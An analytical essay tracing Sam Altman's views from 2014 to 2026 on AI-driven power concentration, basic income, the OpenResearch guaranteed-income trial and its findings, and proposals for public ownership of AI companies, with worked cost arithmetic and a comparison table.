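Suppose the office in Altman's essay has 300 good laptops, each performing 10 trillion operations a second without interruption. They would need roughly 1,000 years to complete 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold above which California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, classes a model as a frontier model. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, and the improvements worked equally well on laptops, by about 2030 the laptops could train an equally capable model in a year. This estimate is optimistic because linked laptops would waste much of their time exchanging data, and the office would also have to discover or copy the better algorithms.

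By then the large companies would have much stronger models. The office could still be dangerous if causing a catastrophe requires only a fixed level of ability, rather than a lead over the defenders. Altman's proposed strategy of keeping the good side's technology ahead works only if a lead is required. A lead in AI may not protect people from a pathogen if vaccines take months to make and distribute.

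Small groups can download a model instead of training one. Companies release "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, modify and run. OpenAI released two in 2025, and the smaller can run on a good laptop. The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Once a group has downloaded an open model, its developer cannot take it back.

A gang that could never train its own model can run one that others trained to write fraudulent emails or look for flaws in a company's software. This supports Altman's general claim that software gives small groups more power, but it is very weak evidence for his claim about catastrophe, which concerned far greater harm.

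Both kinds of power are growing at once because models cost a lot to invent but little to copy. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), points out that companies must recover much of the enormous cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. Very few companies can afford to keep paying for that lead, while abilities that were exclusive a year ago become available to almost anyone.

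### Altman's worry in 2026

Altman now talks much more about control by a few companies. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote on his blog that power "cannot be too concentrated" and that a few AI labs should not make the most consequential decisions about the future. Later that month, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a choice between a future in which a "small handful of companies" controls superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralized way. He still listed new pathogens and cyberattacks among the risks.

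By August he was connecting the two dangers. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports an interview in which he said that people frightened of losing control of AI might give up too much liberty for safety, which he feared could leave a handful of companies or people in charge. He had asked for safeguards in 2015 because small groups might become too dangerous, but was now warning that excessive safeguards could give other small groups too much power.

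His company, OpenAI, is one of them. It keeps its most capable models closed, and the argument for spreading AI widely is also an argument for selling more of it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, his April principles emphasize access for users and do not offer a range of competing providers as the alternative to concentration. He did tell CNBC in June that the world would rightly demand several providers. But access does not give users control over the models. A small business that runs on OpenAI's models can do things it could not do before, but OpenAI still sets the price and can change or withdraw the model.

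Altman's competitors say similar things. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei has expressed discomfort with how suddenly power has gathered in the industry. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Meta's Zuckerberg called concentration the biggest AI risk. Their agreement makes the danger harder to dismiss, but all three men run companies that would have to give up some power to reduce it.

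## From redistribution to basic income and public ownership

In the 2015 essay, Altman was certain that governments would redistribute wealth, but he did not say how. He had been more specific a year earlier, in *Technology and wealth inequality* (January 2014). If society could not find new work for billions of people, he wrote, it would face "a new idle class" and the government would have to give these people money. As an example, he suggested a basic income of $15,000 a year for any adult who wanted it.

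### The cost of $15,000 a year

Altman put the cost at about $3.5 trillion a year, a little over 20% of GDP. That implies about 233 million recipients, slightly fewer than the number of American adults at the time. He thought the payment could replace existing entitlement spending worth perhaps 10% of GDP, which would leave about $1.75 trillion to raise. The federal government collected about $3 trillion in revenue that year, so revenue would have had to rise by more than half.

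Even the saving is doubtful. Ten percent of GDP was roughly what the federal government spent on Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid, its main pension and health programs. The average retired worker received about $15,500 a year from Social Security. Many pensioners would therefore have exchanged their pension for a slightly smaller payment and lost their health insurance.

Altman suggested cutting the cost by phasing out the payment for people with higher incomes. If the payment shrank by 25 cents for every dollar earned above $30,000, someone earning $50,000 would receive $10,000 instead of $15,000. They would also keep 25 cents less of each extra dollar they earned, as if they were paying an additional tax. Altman left open whether recipients should have to work ten hours a week. With either the phase-out or the work requirement, the payment would no longer be a basic income in the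 usual sense.

Altman himself doubted that basic income would do much about the feeling of inequality, and he believed that most people want to be productive. To the worry that recipients would waste their time on the internet, he replied that a small percentage doing something valuable would be enough, because some people create 10,000 times more value than others. Startup investors think about their portfolios in the same way, expecting a few successes to pay for many failures. His preferred remedy in 2014 was to teach many more people about technology, but he left both this and basic income out of the 2015 essay.

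### From an idea to an experiment

In *Basic Income*, a post on Y Combinator's website, Altman (2016) offered to fund a five-year study that would give Americans enough money to live on "with no strings attached". He was now fairly confident that some version of basic income would one day exist nationally. He wanted to know whether recipients would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received.

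In May, Altman and two colleagues announced a small pilot in Oakland, California, and a research director, Elizabeth Rhodes. They conceded in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016) that a basic income seemed "fiscally challenging today", but argued that technology capable of replacing most jobs would also create abundant resources and make living much cheaper. In 2014 Altman had tried to work out how the existing economy could fund a basic income, but he now expected a richer future economy to fund it.

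Y Combinator's research arm became independent and took the name OpenResearch in 2020. Its main trial began that November and ran until October 2023.

### What the trial found

The trial paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois and had an average household income of about $29,900. A lottery decided who received the larger payment, so later differences between the groups were very probably due to the extra money. Only people on low incomes could take part, so this was a guaranteed income trial. The organizers also excluded people in subsidized housing and households with someone on federal disability benefits, because the payments might have made them lose that help.

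The researchers published their first results in July 2024 and revised them in September 2025. The revised version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that recipients' other income was about $1,800 a year lower than it would have been without the payments. Their labor market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Incomes rose in both groups over the three years, but more slowly among recipients.

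Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group and gave up about 16 cents of other income for each extra dollar. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount, and the household as a whole gave up about 29 cents per dollar. A typical recipient's household was therefore about $8,100 a year better off.

The 2024 estimates were smaller. A newsletter from the University of Toronto, where Eva Vivalt teaches economics, put the loss of income at $1,500 a year and the reduction in work at 1.3 hours a week. In the first version of the paper, participation fell by 2 percentage points, about half the later figure. Many accounts of the trial still use these numbers and so understate its effect on work.

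Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, and could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but overall they were no more likely to have started one. One possible exception was Black recipients. WIRED's *An OpenAI-Backed Nonprofit Gave $1,000 a Month to Poor People* (2024) reported that by the third year they were 9 points more likely than the control group to say they had started or helped to start a business.

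Measures of recipients' well-being rose in the first year of payments and then returned to the control group's level. OpenResearch's report, quoted by Futurism, found that stress and food insecurity also eased only temporarily, and concluded that "cash alone" could not solve problems such as chronic illness or expensive housing.

These results fit the better evidence from elsewhere. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) reviewed 122 American pilots in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. In the 30 randomized pilots that reported effects on employment, the average effect was an increase of 0.8 percentage points. But half of those pilots paid 151 people or fewer, and many lost track of a large share of their participants. In the four that paid at least 500 people, the average effect was a decrease of 3.2 points.

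### Who paid for it

Published accounts differ on the trial's funding. The payments must have totaled about $39.6 million, since 1,000 people received $36,000 each and 2,000 received $1,800 each. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent* gives total funding of $45 million, including $14 million from Altman, $15 million from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij of the software company GitLab. But it also states that 3,000 people received $1,000 a month, which would have cost $108 million.

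The University of Toronto newsletter attributes $24 million of the payments to OpenAI. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that OpenResearch received more than $20 million from Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit arm together. These figures agree if Altman gave $14 million, OpenAI's nonprofit gave about $10 million and the newsletter credited OpenAI with both. So Altman and OpenAI probably covered more than half of the payments, though the National Science Foundation also supported the research. Their money is unlikely to have biased the results, which were disappointing for supporters of basic income.

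### Why the trial cannot settle the question

Altman wanted to know what would happen if technology eliminated traditional jobs and everyone received enough to live on. The trial took place when jobs were plentiful, especially in its last two years. It shows how much less people work when they have a choice, but very little about how they would live if there were no jobs.

The payments were also temporary, and recipients knew when they would end. A cashier who quit because of a three-year payment would need a new job in the fourth year, so a permanent payment might reduce work more. At $1,000 a month, the payments were slightly below the official poverty line for a single person, so they fell short of Altman's definition of a basic income.

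A universal payment would affect even people who did not change their behavior. If everyone in Dallas received $1,000 a month, landlords could raise rents, employers might have to offer more for unpleasant jobs, and someone would have to pay the taxes to fund it. A thousand recipients scattered over 19 counties were too few to cause any of these effects.

Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, which provides some evidence on the effects of a universal and permanent payment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018) that the dividend had not reduced total employment. They suggested that residents' extra spending created enough work to offset any reduction. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to let most people stop working.

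### A tax on companies and land

Altman changed his approach well before the trial ended. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labor towards zero and shift power from workers to the owners of capital. He wrote that most people would be worse off without new policies. This forecast was much gloomier than his 2015 remark about median wages. He now blamed AI specifically, and counted it as a fourth great revolution. He also concluded that taxing income would become less effective as wages lost importance.

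Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would give it shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and money to every citizen over 18.

Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double in ten years, for a total of $160 trillion. He subtracted 15% because the tax would make these assets less attractive, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. He rounded this to $13,500.

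The $13,500 is less than Altman had suggested in 2014, even before adjusting for inflation, so the plan relies on falling prices. He asked readers to imagine housing, food and everything else halving in price every two years. After ten years, $13,500 would buy what $432,000 bought at the start. He presented this as something technology could achieve, not as a forecast. US consumer prices have risen by more than a fifth since he wrote.

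The plan is more radical than its 2.5% rate suggests. If a company issues 2.5% more shares every year, its original owners hold only about half of it after 28 years, unless they buy shares back. Altman foresaw other difficulties, including companies staying private or moving abroad to avoid the tax, and voters repeatedly raising their own payments. To address the last problem, he proposed a constitutional amendment limiting the rate.

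### Computing power, shares and a public wealth fund

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman suggested a "universal basic compute". Everyone would receive a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research. Most people would presumably sell it and receive a cash payment that rose and fell with the price of computing. In 2025 he said that he would rather have an ownership share in what AI creates than a regular check, because he would feel part of something growing.

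OpenAI took up the idea of ownership on April 6, 2026, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay.

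That spring, Altman said he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once did. He also admitted that AI had eliminated fewer jobs than he had expected. His case for a fund therefore depends less on mass unemployment than his earlier case for basic income did. Citizens could want a share of AI's profits even if most of them still had jobs.

### Sanders and the 5% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted a much larger share. In early June he announced a plan to give the public a 50% stake in the big AI companies, and Altman asked to see him. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership*, report that Altman supported public ownership in general but could not accept 50%. They disagreed partly about power, since Sanders wanted the public's stake to be large enough to influence decisions.

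Sanders introduced his bill on June 18. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reports, and create a seven-member commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission would control half the voting shares and could block decisions it considered harmful, according to Tom's Hardware. Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend would pay every American $1,000 a year.

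The arithmetic is right, but the assumed dividend is optimistic. If the companies treated all shareholders alike, they would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Alphabet, one of the most profitable AI developers, pays dividends worth well under 1% of its market value.

President Trump was also interested in a public stake in OpenAI, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for one. By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026). Altman had suggested that every leading AI company do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

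The table compares what these proposals would pay. The last two rows use Sanders' assumption of a 5% dividend, and the fourth row also uses his valuation of the companies.

| Proposal | Payment per person | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's basic income (2014) | $15,000 a year, adults only | Existing benefits; the rest not specified |
| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | about $13,500 a year after ten years, adults only | Yearly 2.5% tax on large companies and land |
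| Sanders' bill (2026) | $1,000 a year | Half of the large AI companies |
| 5% of the same companies | about $100 a year | Shares given by the companies |
| 5% of OpenAI alone, valued at $850 billion | about $6 a year | Shares given by OpenAI |

Altman's proposals have become more politically realistic but far less generous. A payment of $100 a year could not support anyone who had lost a job to AI.

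The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the 5% plan is either based on hype or far too small to cover the damage AI would do. The Fulcrum objects that a single gift of shares would bring only temporary relief, and prefers a permanent fund that replenishes itself.

### Ownership or fixed payments?

In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels argues that if wealth goes mostly to those who "own the robots", people who live on wages need to become owners too. A fixed payment does not grow with AI profits. If those profits triple, a shareholder's $1,000 dividend may become $3,000, while someone with a fixed payment of $1,000 has to persuade Congress to raise it.

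But the dividend can also fall while rent stays the same. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, objects that the fund would put every citizen into "a generative AI mutual fund" and make social programs depend on the industry's success. A government that relied on AI dividends might also hesitate to regulate the companies that paid them. Altman presented this kind of financial stake as an advantage in 2021, when he wrote that people who owned part of the economy would want it to do well.

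If dividends fall because AI companies fail to make products that can replace workers, fewer people will need the money. The risk is more serious if AI does replace workers but competition keeps its price, and so its developers' profits, very low. Customers would gain, but a fund that owned only AI developers could pay little to people who had lost their jobs. OpenAI's version would be better in this case because it would also invest in companies that use AI.

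Salvaggio's criticism that the fund's mechanisms are vague is more convincing. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to decide where the first money should come from, which determines who pays and how much. Altman's 2021 essay, though optimistic, specified a tax rate. OpenAI has since funded research on such questions. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reports that the company divided $1 million among 14 projects, about $70,000 each, and added credits for using its models.

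### Money and worthwhile work

Through most of these changes, Altman has held that money cannot replace having something worthwhile to do. He said so in 2014 and 2015, and again on CNBC in June 2026. He was less worried in the 2021 essay, where he expected people to find new jobs and to spend more time caring for others and enjoying art and nature.

The OpenResearch trial gives his view only weak support. The money did not make recipients lastingly happier, but they also kept most of their work, cutting their hours by only about 5%. Their well-being returned to the control group's level without falling below it, so working slightly less apparently did them no harm. The researchers concluded that people value time away from work highly. These findings are consistent with Altman's belief that most people want to be productive, because a person can enjoy a shorter week and still be miserable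 without a job.

Studies of unemployment are more relevant, and they find that people without jobs are less satisfied with their lives, even after allowing for lost income. But a lack of fulfilling things to do may not be the reason. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, followed long-term unemployed Germans into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose markedly, though their days changed little because they had not been working before. The paper attributes the rise to society expecting unemployed people, but not pensioners, to work. If that is right, losing work might hurt much less in a world where hardly anyone had a job.
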